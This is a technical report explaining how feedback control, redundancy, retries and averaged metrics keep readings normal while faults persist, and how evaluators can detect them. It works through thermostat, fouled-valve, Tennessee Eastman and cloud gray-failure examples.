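# How compensation in automated systems hides where stress lands, and how evaluators can find it

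## What compensation is and why a normal reading can mislead

Automated systems often keep working normally after something in them has gone wrong, because another part makes up the difference. Engineers and physicians both call this compensation. Chemical plants, aircraft, power grids and cloud computing services depend on it, as does the human body, which can hold its blood pressure steady despite considerable bleeding. Compensation is mostly a benefit, and often the reason for having the automation at all. But it causes problems for an evaluator, meaning anyone who has to judge whether a system is sound, because the reading an evaluator would naturally check is the one the system works to keep normal.

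Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C and goes out, leaving a window open when it is 0°C outside. The room stays at 20°C, but the boiler fires for 54 minutes in each hour instead of the 24 it needs with the window shut. The room temperature is the *controlled variable*, the reading that the system is designed to hold, and 20°C is its *target*. The cold air coming in is the *disturbance*. The boiler's firing time is the *control effort*, which is whatever the system changes or uses to hold the controlled variable, and its *limit* is 60 minutes in each hour. The open window adds to the boiler's load and the gas bill, but the thermometer on the wall still reads 20°C.

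The difference appears when it gets colder outside. Suppose that the room loses heat in proportion to the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The boiler could hold 20°C until the outside air fell to about −30°C with the window shut, but only to about −2°C with it open. At −5°C with the window open, the room settles near 17°C. The economist George Selgin, quoted in Econlib (2013), described a heater at its limit. His living room had dropped to 62°F with the thermostat at 68°F, and a guest suggested setting it to 80°F, which would not have helped because the heater was already running at full power.

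Even a correct reading may cover less than it seems to. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) points out that a candle next to a room thermostat appears to cool the rest of the room without warming the thermostat, because the heating cuts back. Averages cause a related problem. A landlord with ten flats may look only at their mean temperature. This is an *aggregate indicator*, a single figure that sums or averages over many parts, users or moments. If nine flats are at 20.5°C and one is at 15°C, the mean is 19.95°C, and only the tenant of the cold flat would notice anything wrong.

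### Compensation, repair, redundancy, tolerance and graceful degradation

Compensation is an automatic or human response that keeps a chosen reading near its target by offsetting a disturbance without removing its cause. Several other responses can also keep a system running after a fault, but they require different checks.

| Response | The cause | The reading | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|---|
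| Compensation | Remains, and continuing effort offsets it | Stays near the target | The boiler fires for longer |
| Repair | Gone | Returns to the target at the usual effort | Somebody shuts the window |
| Redundancy | Remains in the failed part, which is out of use | Stays near the target once a spare takes over | The boiler breaks and a second one starts |
| Tolerance | Remains but has no effect | Does not move | The window latch breaks but the window stays shut |
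| Graceful degradation | Remains | Falls visibly, to a level the working parts can support | One of two boilers breaks and the room settles at 16°C |

Engineering vocabularies define some of these terms differently. In Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, *redundancy* (2015) means the provision of more than one means for performing a function, which fits the table well enough. Electropedia's *fault tolerance* (2015) is much wider than the table's "tolerance", since it covers any ability to continue functioning with certain faults present. By that definition, the boiler with the open window is fault-tolerant, and so is a system with a spare. An evaluator needs the narrower sense, in which no part has to do extra work, because those are the only cases with no extra effort to look for.

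"Compensation" has a special meaning in computing. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell use it when a system's faulty state contains enough redundant information to eliminate the error, as when a code lets a computer correct a damaged bit. Their definition doesn't involve a target or continuing effort. The international standard ISO/IEC 9837, available as Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), defines 44 resilience techniques, and compensation is not among them. The nearest is probably buffering, which uses excess capacity to reduce degradation.

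The word "restored" can also mislead. Electropedia's entry *restoration* (2015) applies the term whenever a system returns to its working state after a failure, whether or not anyone has found the cause. An incident log in which every entry ends in "service restored" could therefore describe a series of repairs or a single unrepaired fault that keeps recurring.

"Masking" also has more than one meaning. For an evaluator, it means that compensation keeps an indicator normal while the underlying disturbance persists or grows. Electropedia's entry for *fault masking* (2015) defines it as one fault preventing the detection of another, and notes that this may conceal a progressive loss of redundancy. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault masking" for compensation that runs all the time without first detecting an error. They also warn that the loss it conceals may eventually be fatal, so practical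 designs generally combine masking with error detection. Computer engineers had therefore recognised the danger in their own field, but they described it as a loss of redundancy rather than as rising effort.

### Two hard cases: the spare disk and the successful retry

Take a storage system that keeps copies of its data on several disks, with a few idle spares in the same cabinet. When a disk fails, the system switches in a spare, copies the data onto it and carries on. The new disk works as well as the old one did, but on the account that Avižienis and colleagues give, the system has only isolated the faulty part and reconfigured itself around it. Removing the fault is corrective maintenance, which requires an external agent, here a technician with a new disk. The switch is therefore an example of redundancy, and repair happens only when the technician replaces the failed disk. Until then,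 the system has one spare fewer than before, and an indicator that shows only whether the data are available does not show this loss. The surviving disks also compensate to some extent for a few hours, while they handle the failed disk's share of requests and supply the data for the new copy.

An evaluator has to identify why a disk failed before labeling its replacement as compensation or as redundancy followed by repair. Suppose a broken fan lets the cabinet overheat, and a disk fails every month. Each replacement on its own is redundancy followed by repair, but the series of replacements is compensation for the fan, which is still broken. The controlled variable is the number of healthy copies, and the control effort is the number of disks replaced per month.

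A single successful retry is harder to classify because it looks the same whether the fault has passed or continues. A program sends a request to a server, gets no answer, sends it again and gets one. Wikipedia's *Redundancy (engineering)* calls performing the same operation multiple times time redundancy. That description is right if a brief network glitch lost the first request, and nothing needs repair. But if the server keeps dropping one request in five, the retries are compensation.

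Over many requests the two come apart. Let each attempt fail with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let the program make up to three attempts. Users then see a failure with probability *p*³, and the average request costs 1 + *p* + *p*² attempts. At *p* = 0.01, users see one failure in a million and a request costs 1.01 attempts. At *p* = 0.2, the success rate is still 99.2%, and a request costs 1.24 attempts. The underlying fault has become twenty times as frequent, and a dashboard that rounds to whole percentages has moved from 100 to 99. The traffic to the server, meanwhile, has grown by more than a fifth. (Independence is a generous assumption. A server in difficulty will often fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first.)

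### Camouflage and decompensation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in the process industries, where automation had left many human operators with little to do except watch. Drawing on vigilance experiments, she argued that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so operators have to rely on alarms. Alarms detect sudden failures fairly easily. But she wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a slow failure by counteracting each change in the variable, so that no trend becomes apparent until it is beyond control. She recommended that the automatic equipment also monitor variables for unusual movement.

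Bainbridge also drew a stronger conclusion, that "automatic systems should fail obviously." Human performance tends to decline gradually under strain, and the Fitts list, a catalogue of what people and machines each do better, counted this as an advantage of people. Bainbridge did not want computers to imitate it, because gradual decline can be hard to monitor. Her view seems to conflict with the usual case for graceful degradation, which TechTarget's *graceful degradation* presents as a way to prevent catastrophic failure by accepting lower speed or fewer features. Both positions are reasonable. A decline is visible only to someone who is watching the quantity that declines, and if nobody is, graceful degradation gives no more warning than compensation does. Not every system could follow Bainbridge's rule strictly, either. She recognises that some processes, such as an aircraft in the air,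 need stabilising and cannot simply shut down. Since failure in those processes is not obvious, the most one can ask is that the compensation should be.

The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, reads the camouflage passage as an early description of gray failure, which is a partial failure that users of a component feel but its health checks do not report. The two ideas overlap, but the comparison goes a little too far. A survey of users would find a gray failure, because somebody is already suffering from it, but would find nothing when compensation works well and users are content.

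The other source of the idea is medicine. Physicians say that a patient decompensates when the body can no longer make up for a problem such as a weak heart or blood loss. The engineer David Woods and his colleagues, including the physician Richard Cook, brought the term into the study of technical and organisational failure. Woods and Cook start *Incidents* from the premise that any system's capacity to adapt has limits, and that disruptions give information about where those limits lie. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, lists decompensation first among three patterns and defines it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt while disturbances cascade.

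People do much of this compensating. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes how staff anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps, and the organisation performs well. Managers elsewhere then don't see that this work is needed, and they cut the resources that make it possible. This is like fitting a smaller boiler in a heated house because the room has never been cold. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) extends this line of work to AI agents.

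### The evaluator's argument

The evaluator's problem can take the form of a short argument:

Premise 1: A response is holding the reading near its target against a disturbance.

Premise 2: That response has a limit.

Premise 3: The reading does not show how far the response is from its limit.

Conclusion: The reading alone cannot certify that the system is healthy.

A system is "healthy" here if no uncorrected fault is using up its reserve and the reserve is enough for what is likely to come. The reserve is the further disturbance the system can absorb before compensation fails. At 0°C outside, both versions of the heated room read 20°C, but one can take another 30 degrees of cold and the other about 2. Any rule that uses only the reading must give the same answer for both rooms, so it must be wrong about one of them. This does not make a normal reading a bad sign, because most rooms at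 20°C have their windows shut.

Premise 1 is the easiest to find exceptions to. It is false after a true repair, or where a system tolerates a fault in the narrow sense, because there is nothing to offset. It is also false under graceful degradation, where the reading falls, and in an unheated shed, where the thermometer directly measures the cold. *When causation does not imply correlation* describes a way to find out whether a response is holding a given reading, called the Test for Controlled Variables. The evaluator applies a disturbance that ought to move the variable, then checks whether it stays roughly constant while something else changes to oppose the disturbance. Redundancy is a borderline case. Once a spare disk has taken over and the copying is complete, no continuing effort holds the reading up, so the premise is false as written. A parallel argument still applies, because the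 stock of spares is finite and the reading does not include a count of them.

Premise 2 holds for almost every system. Woods argues that every system has boundaries because its resources are finite. This is a general argument rather than a measurement, but a counterexample is hard to imagine. Systems do differ in whether the limit matters. If a boiler can cope with −30°C, an evaluator in a mild climate may ignore its limit. The evaluator should still have some evidence for that judgement, because Woods also argues that boundaries move and that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where they are. Unlike a boiler, an overworked operator or an AI agent that keeps a service running has no rated output to consult.

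Premise 3 depends on how good the control is. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, explained why in a 1956 passage reprinted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics Regulation in Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019). He imagined choosing between two water-baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath has a temperature record that gives no information about what heat or cold reached it. The premise fails with a poor controller, because the reading sags a little as the load rises and an attentive evaluator can use the sag to detect the load. In a good controller, the remaining error still drives the response but may be too small to measure in practice. The premise also fails when a controller reaches its limit, because the reading begins to move, as it did in Selgin's living room, but by then no reserve is left.

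## How feedback control moves a fault from the output to the control effort

The heater in Ashby's better water-bath must have worked harder on some days than on others, so a record of the heater would have been informative even though the temperature record was not. Most industrial controllers follow a rule that brings the controlled variable all the way back to its target and keeps the control effort shifted for as long as the disturbance lasts.

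### Why the error disappears and the extra effort stays

Take the heated room again, with the window shut. Each minute of firing per hour keeps the room 5/6 of a degree warmer than the air outside, so 24 minutes hold it at 20°C when it is 0°C outside. Let *x* be the room temperature, *u* the firing time in minutes per hour, and *d* the disturbance, expressed as the minutes of firing that it adds or takes away. Then

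*x* = 5/6 × (*u* + *d*).

*PID Control*, a textbook chapter on the most common industrial controller, uses the same model with a general constant in place of 5/6. If the outside air falls from 0°C to −5°C, the extra cold cancels six minutes of firing, so *d* goes from 0 to −6. If the boiler stays at 24 minutes, the room drops to 15°C.

A proportional controller adjusts the effort in proportion to the present error, the gap between the target and the reading. If it adds 4.8 minutes of firing for every degree of error, the room settles at 19°C, with the boiler firing for 28.8 minutes. The room cannot reach 20°C, because at zero error the controller would go back to 24 minutes, which is too little for the colder weather. Anyone who reads the thermometer carefully can see the remaining one-degree error, which keeps the extra firing going.

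Integral action gets rid of that error by making the correction cumulative. The controller keeps adding to the effort while the room is too cold and keeps subtracting while it is too warm, and it leaves the effort alone only at zero error. Suppose it waits for the room to settle, adds 0.6 minutes of firing for each degree of error that remains, and repeats:

| Corrections made | Firing time (minutes per hour) | Room settles at | Error |
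|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 15°C | 5 |
| 1 | 27 | 17.5°C | 2.5 |
| 2 | 28.5 | 18.75°C | 1.25 |
| 3 | 29.25 | 19.4°C | 0.6 |
| Many | 30 | 20°C | 0 |

The error halves with each correction, and the corrections add up to six minutes. The controller keeps those six minutes because it subtracts time only when the room is above 20°C. If it went back to 24 minutes, the room would cool and the sequence would start over.

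*PID Control* gives a short general proof. Leaving out a term that responds only to changes in the error, the controller sets

*u* = *K* × (*e* + (1/*T*) × the integral of *e* over time),

where *e* is the error and *K* and *T* are constants that an engineer chooses. Suppose that everything has come to rest, with a constant effort *u*₀ and a constant error *e*₀. The integral of a constant error after time *t* is *e*₀*t*, so *u*₀ = *K* × (*e*₀ + *e*₀*t*/*T*). The right-hand side changes with time unless *e*₀ is zero, while the left-hand side is constant. The error must therefore be zero. Setting *x* to 20 in the equation for the room then gives

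*u*₀ = 24 − *d*.

So the final effort is the undisturbed effort minus the disturbance, and it returns to 24 only if *d* returns to zero. The final temperature doesn't depend on *d*.

The proof assumes that the system comes to rest. In the lecture notes *Integral action*, Boyd makes stability an explicit condition and warns that too much integral action can make a system unstable. The effort must also stay within its limits, and the disturbance must be constant. A steady drift leaves a small permanent error, because the effort has to keep rising and only an error makes it rise. If the outside air cools by one degree a day and the controller makes its correction once an hour, the room stays about 0.08 degrees below target, which few household thermometers would register. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020), in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, compare how step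 and ramp disturbances show up in the data, and suggest charting the controlled variables separately from the manipulated variables, the quantities that a controller adjusts.

### The sensitivity function

Control engineers use the *sensitivity function*, *S*, to describe how well a controller hides a disturbance. It is the disturbance's effect on the output with the controller running, divided by its effect without the controller, and Johansson derives it as this ratio in *Control Theory and Practice*. The formula is *S* = 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the loop gain, the strength with which a change in the output returns through the controller and the plant (whatever the controller acts on). For the proportional controller in the heated room, *L* is 4.8 × 5/6 = 4 and *S* is 1/5, so a cold spell that would have lowered the temperature by five degrees lowers it by only one. With integral action,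 the loop gain for a constant disturbance is infinite, and *S* is zero.

The value of *S* depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that designers want a large loop gain at low frequencies, where most disturbances are. Johansson notes, however, that feedback amplifies disturbances at any frequency where *S* is above 1. A typical controller therefore hides slow faults best, the kind Bainbridge thought operators would miss.

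Feedback control shifts the effect of a disturbance from the output to the control effort. Lanari's *Performance* gives the equations for both. When a disturbance enters alongside the control effort, a share *S* of its effect remains in the output and the effort takes on the other 1 − *S*. Under proportional control, one-fifth of the cold spell's effect remained as the one-degree error, and four-fifths became extra firing, 4.8 minutes out of a possible 6. With integral action, the whole effect becomes extra firing time.

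The same holds when the plant itself gets weaker. Boyd shows that, with integral action in the controller, the steady output is "completely insensitive" to even large changes in the plant's gain, which is the output it produces per unit of effort. This is more worrying for an evaluator than the cold spell, because a loss of gain often means equipment is wearing out.

### A cooling valve that fouls

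Consider a chemical reactor that gives off heat at a steady rate. A controller holds its temperature by opening and closing a cooling-water valve, which sits 40% open when everything is clean. Deposits then build up on the surface through which the heat passes. Engineers call this fouling, and here it cuts the heat transfer by 5% of its original value every month. After *m* months, each percentage point of valve opening removes only (1 − 0.05*m*) times as much heat as it did at the start. The reactor gives off as much heat as before, so the opening *u* has to satisfy *u* × (1 − 0.05*m*) = 40, or

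*u* = 40/(1 − 0.05*m*) percent.

| Month | Heat transfer left | Valve opening | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | On target |
| 3 | 85% | 47% | On target |
| 6 | 70% | 57% | On target |
| 9 | 55% | 73% | On target |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | On target |
| 12 | 40% | 100% | On target, with nothing to spare |
| 13 | 35% | 100% | Rising |

The temperature chart stays flat for a year. In month 13, the fully open valve removes only seven-eighths of the heat, and the temperature starts to climb. The chart would give an evaluator no warning of this, but the valve position could have shown the trouble by month 3.

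Seeing the fault in the valve position is easier than predicting when the valve will be fully open. Suppose an engineer notices the valve at 57% in month 6 and draws a straight line from the starting point. The valve has moved 17 points in six months and has 43 left, so the line reaches 100% in another 15 months. The valve actually covers those 43 points in 6 months. Using only the current rate of about 4.1 points a month gives 10.5 months, which is still far too long. Fouling builds up at a steady rate, but the valve opens faster over time because each further loss of heat transfer takes more travel to offset when the valve is already compensating for earlier losses.

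More data does not correct the error. In month 10, a straight line drawn from the start predicts five more months, when only two remain. In this example, such a line always overstates the remaining time by a factor of 2.5, which is the full valve opening divided by the starting one. A valve that starts at 20% would give a factor of 5, so the systems that appear to have the most spare capacity produce the worst straight-line forecasts. A simple alarm does not help much either, because one that sounds when the valve passes 90% leaves less than four weeks.

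An engineer could do better by plotting 40 divided by the opening, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.7 at month 6 and reaches 0.4, the value for a fully open valve, at month 12. But that requires knowing that fouling reduces cooling by the same proportion at every valve opening, and that the reactor's heat output has not changed. The example also assumes that cooling is proportional to opening. In real equipment, extra water usually brings diminishing returns, so the valve would reach its limit sooner. Watching the control effort is necessary because nothing else moves before month 12, but its trend alone is not enough to predict when the valve will be fully open.

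### The Tennessee Eastman process and Fault 5

To study this effect in a more realistic setting, researchers often use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. It is modeled on a process from the Eastman Chemical Company, with details changed for proprietary reasons. Four gases react to make two liquid products, and the material passes through a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants. The simulator has 41 measured variables and 12 manipulated ones. Without control, the plant drifts until it shuts down. Researchers still use it as a benchmark. For example, *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) uses it to test ways of explaining a fault detector's output.

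Capaci, Bergquist and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Use of Design of Experiments in Industrial Processes*, used the simulator to show how control can mislead an experimenter. In 12 runs of 50 simulated hours each, they changed two settings that no controller was using, the stripper's steam valve and the speed of the reactor's agitator, switching each between 40% and 60%. The average reactor temperature was 120.40°C in every run, but the reactor's cooling valve averaged about 42.5% open at the lower agitator speed and about 39.8% at the higher speed. Capaci and colleagues warn that somebody who analysed only the temperature would wrongly conclude that the agitator has no effect on the reactor's heat, because the effects are "masked and displaced" to the manipulated variables.

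Among the simulator's ready-made faults, Fault 5 is the clearest case of displacement. The water entering the condenser's cooling system suddenly becomes warmer. Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019) report in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* that about 32 variables then begin to oscillate, but that after about 10 hours all 41 measurements are back at their set points (the targets). The only variable in the data that remains displaced is the flow of cooling water to the condenser, which the controller has raised to make up for the warmer supply.

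Sun and colleagues compared five detection methods on 40 hours of data after the fault. Four were forms of principal component analysis (PCA), which learns from normal operation how the variables move together and flags samples that do not fit. The reduced versions keep only the strongest patterns, 12 of 52 in the basic model, and combine the rest into a single score. The full versions keep all the patterns, and the dynamic versions also include the previous sample. The fifth was a neural network that predicts the next sample and estimates its own uncertainty. Sun and colleagues set all five to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal samples.

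| Method | Samples flagged after Fault 5 | Samples flagged in three faults that control absorbs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced PCA | 32.6% | 7–11% |
| Reduced dynamic PCA | 34.5% | 6–11% |
| Full PCA | 100% | 15–27% |
| Full dynamic PCA | 100% | 21–37% |
| Bayesian recurrent neural network | 100% | 5–7% |

The two reduced models mostly missed the lasting part of Fault 5. The plant visibly oscillated for the first 10 hours, which make up a quarter of the samples. If reduced PCA flagged all of those samples, it flagged only about one in ten of the rest, even though the fault was still present. An operator would have seen an alarm come on and then mostly clear, as if the problem had gone away.

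Sun and colleagues attribute the miss to the reduced models' failure to detect the shift in the condenser's water flow. This probably happens because the shift is fairly small and the leftover score adds it to the ordinary scatter of many other variables. A full model instead divides each pattern by its normal spread, so a small departure counts heavily if the plant rarely varies in that direction. Because of this sensitivity, the full models also reacted to the faults that the controllers compensated for at once, and they flagged several variables unrelated to the problem. The neural network avoided this trade-off on these faults, which is encouraging, although a simulator with known faults is an easier setting than a working plant.

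### The fault appears to be somewhere else

Finding a fault also means finding the part that has failed. In Fault 5, the only reading still abnormal after 10 hours is the flow through the condenser's water valve, though the valve itself is working properly. McNabb and Qin (2005), in *Fault Diagnosis in the Feedback-Invariant Subspace of Closed-Loop Systems*, showed that feedback control obscures the source of a fault and makes it difficult to isolate. A controller transfers the fault's effect to whatever it adjusts, and that adjustment may disturb other parts of the plant.

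A faulty sensor can make a healthy part's record look unusual. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room starts to read one degree too high. The controller cuts the firing until the thermometer reads 20°C again, so the room is now at 19°C. At 0°C outside, the boiler fires for 22.8 minutes instead of 24. The faulty thermometer shows the target temperature, while the healthy boiler's shorter firing time looks like an improvement, as if somebody had insulated the house. Bias in a pressure sensor is also among the early mix-ups in *OperAItor* (2026), a test of language-model agents that supervise a simulated chemical process.

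McNabb and Qin's remedy relies on the time it takes a controller's reaction to a disturbance to reach the output. Because of this delay, the newest part of each measurement is still unaffected by the reaction. They extract that part with a mathematical projection and can then apply standard PCA to it. The projection requires at least one time delay in the loop, which most systems have, but no model of the plant or the controller. They illustrate the procedure on one simulated example, which is enough to explain the idea but gives little evidence of how well it would work in a noisy plant.

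Sun and colleagues also relied on early evidence to diagnose Fault 5. The outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water rose first. They inferred a warmer water supply from that rise and the later increase in the condenser's water flow. An evaluator who arrived on the second day and looked only at current readings would see little besides the increased flow.

### Is masking simply what control is for?

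A control engineer could fairly object to treating any of this as a defect. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) lists the main things feedback can do: stabilise an unstable system, reduce the effect of disturbances on the output, and make the system less sensitive to changes in the plant. The last two are what this report calls masking. The Tennessee Eastman plant could not run without control. The engineer could add that the information about the fault has only moved. In the heated room, the firing time gives the exact size of the disturbance, and full PCA flagged every sample after Fault 5.

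This reply is largely right, and it is a good reason not to sound an alarm every time a controller compensates for a fault. Sun and colleagues argue that alerts about faults that control has already dealt with come to look like false alarms and erode operators' trust. It is harder to decide which of these faults still warrant an alert. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, test a different fault in the same simulated plant, a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. The controller opens the valve further and holds the temperature. Lippi and colleagues count it as a success that their method raises no alarm. Sun and colleagues put the same fault in a class that operators ought to hear about, because the plant is no longer running as intended. Both views are defensible if the valve can still open much further.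 If it were already at 95%, silence would be a mistake, but a test that detects only whether the plant's behaviour has changed cannot determine whether an alarm is needed.

The reply also assumes that somebody has logged the effort and can interpret the log. Logging the wrong version of the effort can be almost as bad as not logging it at all. Suppose a worn valve opens only 80% as far as its controller commands. To open the valve to 40%, the controller has to command 50%. A log of actual positions shows a normal 40%, and only a log of commands reveals the wear. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses commanded effort for this reason.

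A fault is also harder to see in any one control effort when several controllers share the work. In the experiment by Capaci and colleagues, moving the stripper's steam valve by 20 points shifted the efforts of four control loops at once. The reactor's cooling valve moved by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and two of the other adjustments changed by less than half a percent. Repeated runs under controlled conditions revealed these shifts, but an operator watching any one of them would probably have taken it for noise. Lippi and colleagues simulated a severe loss of one of the plant's feeds and recorded how the plant responded to a small test signal. The responses of the reactor pressure and the cooling valve each stayed inside their normal 95% bands, but a test that combined three variables clearly separated the faulty runs from the healthy ones. Ordinary monitoring can detect the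 feed loss, since all five methods in the comparison by Sun and colleagues flagged it in every sample. But the result from Lippi and colleagues shows that an evaluator can find a manipulated variable normal and still miss a fault.

Even a single, well-logged control effort is hard to interpret if it varies for ordinary reasons. If a reactor gives off 11% more heat because the factory is busier, a clean valve will move from 40% to about 44%. Two months of fouling will move it by the same amount. Random variation can also hide a fault. In *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, Sun and Qin simulated a controller that constantly corrected for noise, so its effort normally varied by about ±2 units. When a fault shifted the effort by 2.05 units, nearly half of the faulty samples stayed inside that range. With the controller switched off, the effort no longer fluctuated and every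 faulty sample stood out, which is why retuning a controller can sometimes expose a fault.

Li, Zhao and Huang (2018), in *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control*, try to separate faults from ordinary operating changes by the plant's dynamics. They argue that when operators change the operating conditions, the manipulated variables settle at new levels and then fluctuate much as before, whereas a real fault is too serious for the controllers to compensate for and makes the fluctuations unusual. This should reduce unnecessary alarms, but it assumes that the controllers fail to compensate for real faults. If a controller copes well with a fault, the manipulated variables will also settle at new levels and fluctuate normally, so the fouled valve could pass for a change in production for most of its year.

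## Where the displaced stress goes and how averages hide it

The fouled reactor kept to its target temperature because a valve opened further, so anyone who logged the valve had some chance of finding the fault. Stress can also travel well beyond the control loop. *Displacement* is the movement of stress from the part that somebody watches to another part, group or time. The human body does this after heavy bleeding, when it withdraws blood flow from the gut and skin. In a building where one boiler heats ten flats, an open window could displace stress to any of six destinations:

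| Destination | In the heated building |
|---|---|
| An actuator (the device that carries out a controller's commands) | The boiler fires for longer |
| A shared reserve | The boiler has less heat to spare for the other flats on a very cold night |
| Neighbouring components | The boiler's vibration loosens the pump beside it |
| A minority of users | The flat at the end of the pipe stays at 15°C |
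| A later time | The boiler wears out two years early |
| People who fill the gap | The caretaker gets up at night to adjust the radiators |

All six have documented cases in computing. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) describes an incident, reported by the engineers involved, in which a fan in a server stopped working. The other fans compensated by running at maximum speed, and their vibration slowed the server's disks. The stress had passed from the dead fan to the working fans, which are actuators, and then to the disks, which are nearby but play no part in cooling. An engineer who tested the disks away from the vibration would have found nothing wrong with them.

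The best record of a shared reserve being used up comes from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters of AI chips in which each rack's network switch has more links to the rest of the network than it normally needs. When a link breaks, traffic takes another one and users notice nothing, but each break uses up part of a reserve shared by every server on the switch. On a test network of 24 servers, once some switches had lost more than half of their spare links, several pairs of servers lost a significant amount of bandwidth when all the servers exchanged data at once.

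The same clusters show stress moving to a later time. If several links are down, an operator in a hurry may replace only one, which gets the customer's job running again but leaves little margin for the next breakage. Xiong and colleagues found that the average time between a server's first and second incidents was 719 hours, but that the gap had shrunk to 152 hours by the twentieth incident. They attribute the decline to redundancy hiding problems until more accumulate. Their explanation is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. Each average includes only servers that had another incident, so the later averages come from the servers most prone to incidents. The averages would show a similar decline if some servers had always been bad and none ever got worse.

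Stress can also fall only on users who do one particular thing. Over three months, 4.7% of the servers in one of the Azure datasets slowed down. When engineers ran six common workloads on the affected servers, 21.5% of those servers were slow on only one workload. Customers who didn't run that workload might have noticed no problem. Gunawi and colleagues report a network fault that lost 40% of large packets but no small ones. A health check that sends only small packets would have missed this fault.

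### How an average hides a badly served minority

Suppose that a cloud service has 1,000 customers who all send it the same number of requests. For 990 of them, 0.01% of requests fail. For the other ten, 8% fail, or about one in twelve. The overall failure rate is

(990 × 0.01% + 10 × 8%) / 1,000 = 0.09%,

which passes a target of 99.9% success. The ten customers are 1% of the total and have 89% of the failures. Things could get a good deal worse without breaking the target. If 999 customers were at 0.01%, the last one could lose 90% of its requests and the service would still pass.

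A second service might have the same overall rate because every customer sees 0.09% of requests fail. The table compares a typical day's data from each service, assuming every customer sends 1,000 requests a day.

| Statistic | Failures spread evenly | Failures concentrated on ten customers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Median customer | 0.1% | 0% |
| Worst customer | About 0.5% | About 9% |
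| 99.5th percentile of customers | About 0.4% | About 8% |
| Standard deviation between customers | About 0.1% | About 0.8% |
| Worst of 20 equal regions | About 0.12% | About 1.6% if all ten share a region, 0.2% if they are in ten different ones |

The median is misleading here because it looks better for the service with the problem. The other statistics distinguish the two services, but each has a drawback.

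The worst customer's failure rate is the most direct measure and the noisiest. Even when every customer has the same underlying rate of 0.09%, the unluckiest of 1,000 will have about five failures in a day, so an alarm set at 0.2% would sound constantly. The noise grows quickly as traffic falls. If each customer sent only ten requests a day, the unluckiest customer of the evenly run service would typically lose one of them, a rate of 10%, which is higher than the 8% that signals real trouble. The evaluator would need about 100 days of data to reproduce the figures in the table.

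A percentile is steadier because one customer's bad results hardly move it, but the evaluator has to decide in advance how small a group to ignore. The 99th percentile would miss the problem here, since the ten badly served customers lie just above it. The standard deviation uses every customer's data and needs no cut-off, but it doesn't identify the affected customers, and a single customer with a broken program can inflate it. Grouping customers by region reduces the noise most, because each region has 50,000 requests a day, but it works well only if the fault follows regional lines. Otherwise the ten customers are spread across ten groups, and the other customers' results dilute theirs.

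Xiong and colleagues' system runs the same benchmark repeatedly on each server and compares the whole distribution of results, rather than a single statistic, with that of healthy servers. However, a server does no work for customers while it is being tested.

Real faults are often this concentrated. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers, with 504 graphics processors (GPUs), used to train a large language model. Over 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a training run. If exclusions had been spread evenly, those three would have accounted for about 5%. Exclusions aren't a pure measure of faults, because operators sometimes left a server out as a precaution, and probably did so more often with servers they already distrusted.

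### Gray failure and differential observability

In the example of the 1,000 customers, the data needed to find the problem exist, but the average hides them. Sometimes the monitoring system never receives the data at all. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a talk about experience at Microsoft Azure, explain that cloud companies have ample resources to replace broken components, but can use them only on failures they detect. A server that stops completely is easy to detect, so the major breakdowns tend to come from subtler faults, called gray failures.

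Li and Huang argue that the key feature of a gray failure is *differential observability*, meaning that a fault affects applications but the system's failure detectors may not detect it. Even a severe fault, such as a server running at a tenth of its normal speed, is not a gray failure if the health check reports it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers every ping and returns the success code from its health-check address while one of its processor cores is faulty or its memory is overloaded. The check is correct about everything it tests, but it doesn't test everything customers need from the server, which is a reason to use a service's own clients as observers.

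The idea comes from a 2017 paper by Peng Huang and colleagues at Microsoft. The data storage blog StorageMojo picked out its most surprising finding, that more redundancy can lower availability. If one of a cloud network's core switches stops, the network's protocols send traffic through the others. Extra switches therefore protect against a switch that stops, but not against one that silently drops some of its packets. The protocols detect the missing packets and resend them, often through the same switch, so the data arrive late and nothing takes the switch out of service.

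The damage depends on how many servers each request involves. Suppose every core switch has a 1% chance of being in this state at any moment, and one request needs answers from 1,000 servers. At least one switch is faulty about 10% of the time with ten switches, and about 33% of the time with 40. Even with 40, roughly 25 of the 1,000 answers pass through the faulty switch, so if it drops a fair share of its packets, nearly every request during those times waits for at least one late answer. Going from ten switches to 40 therefore makes slow periods more than three times as common.

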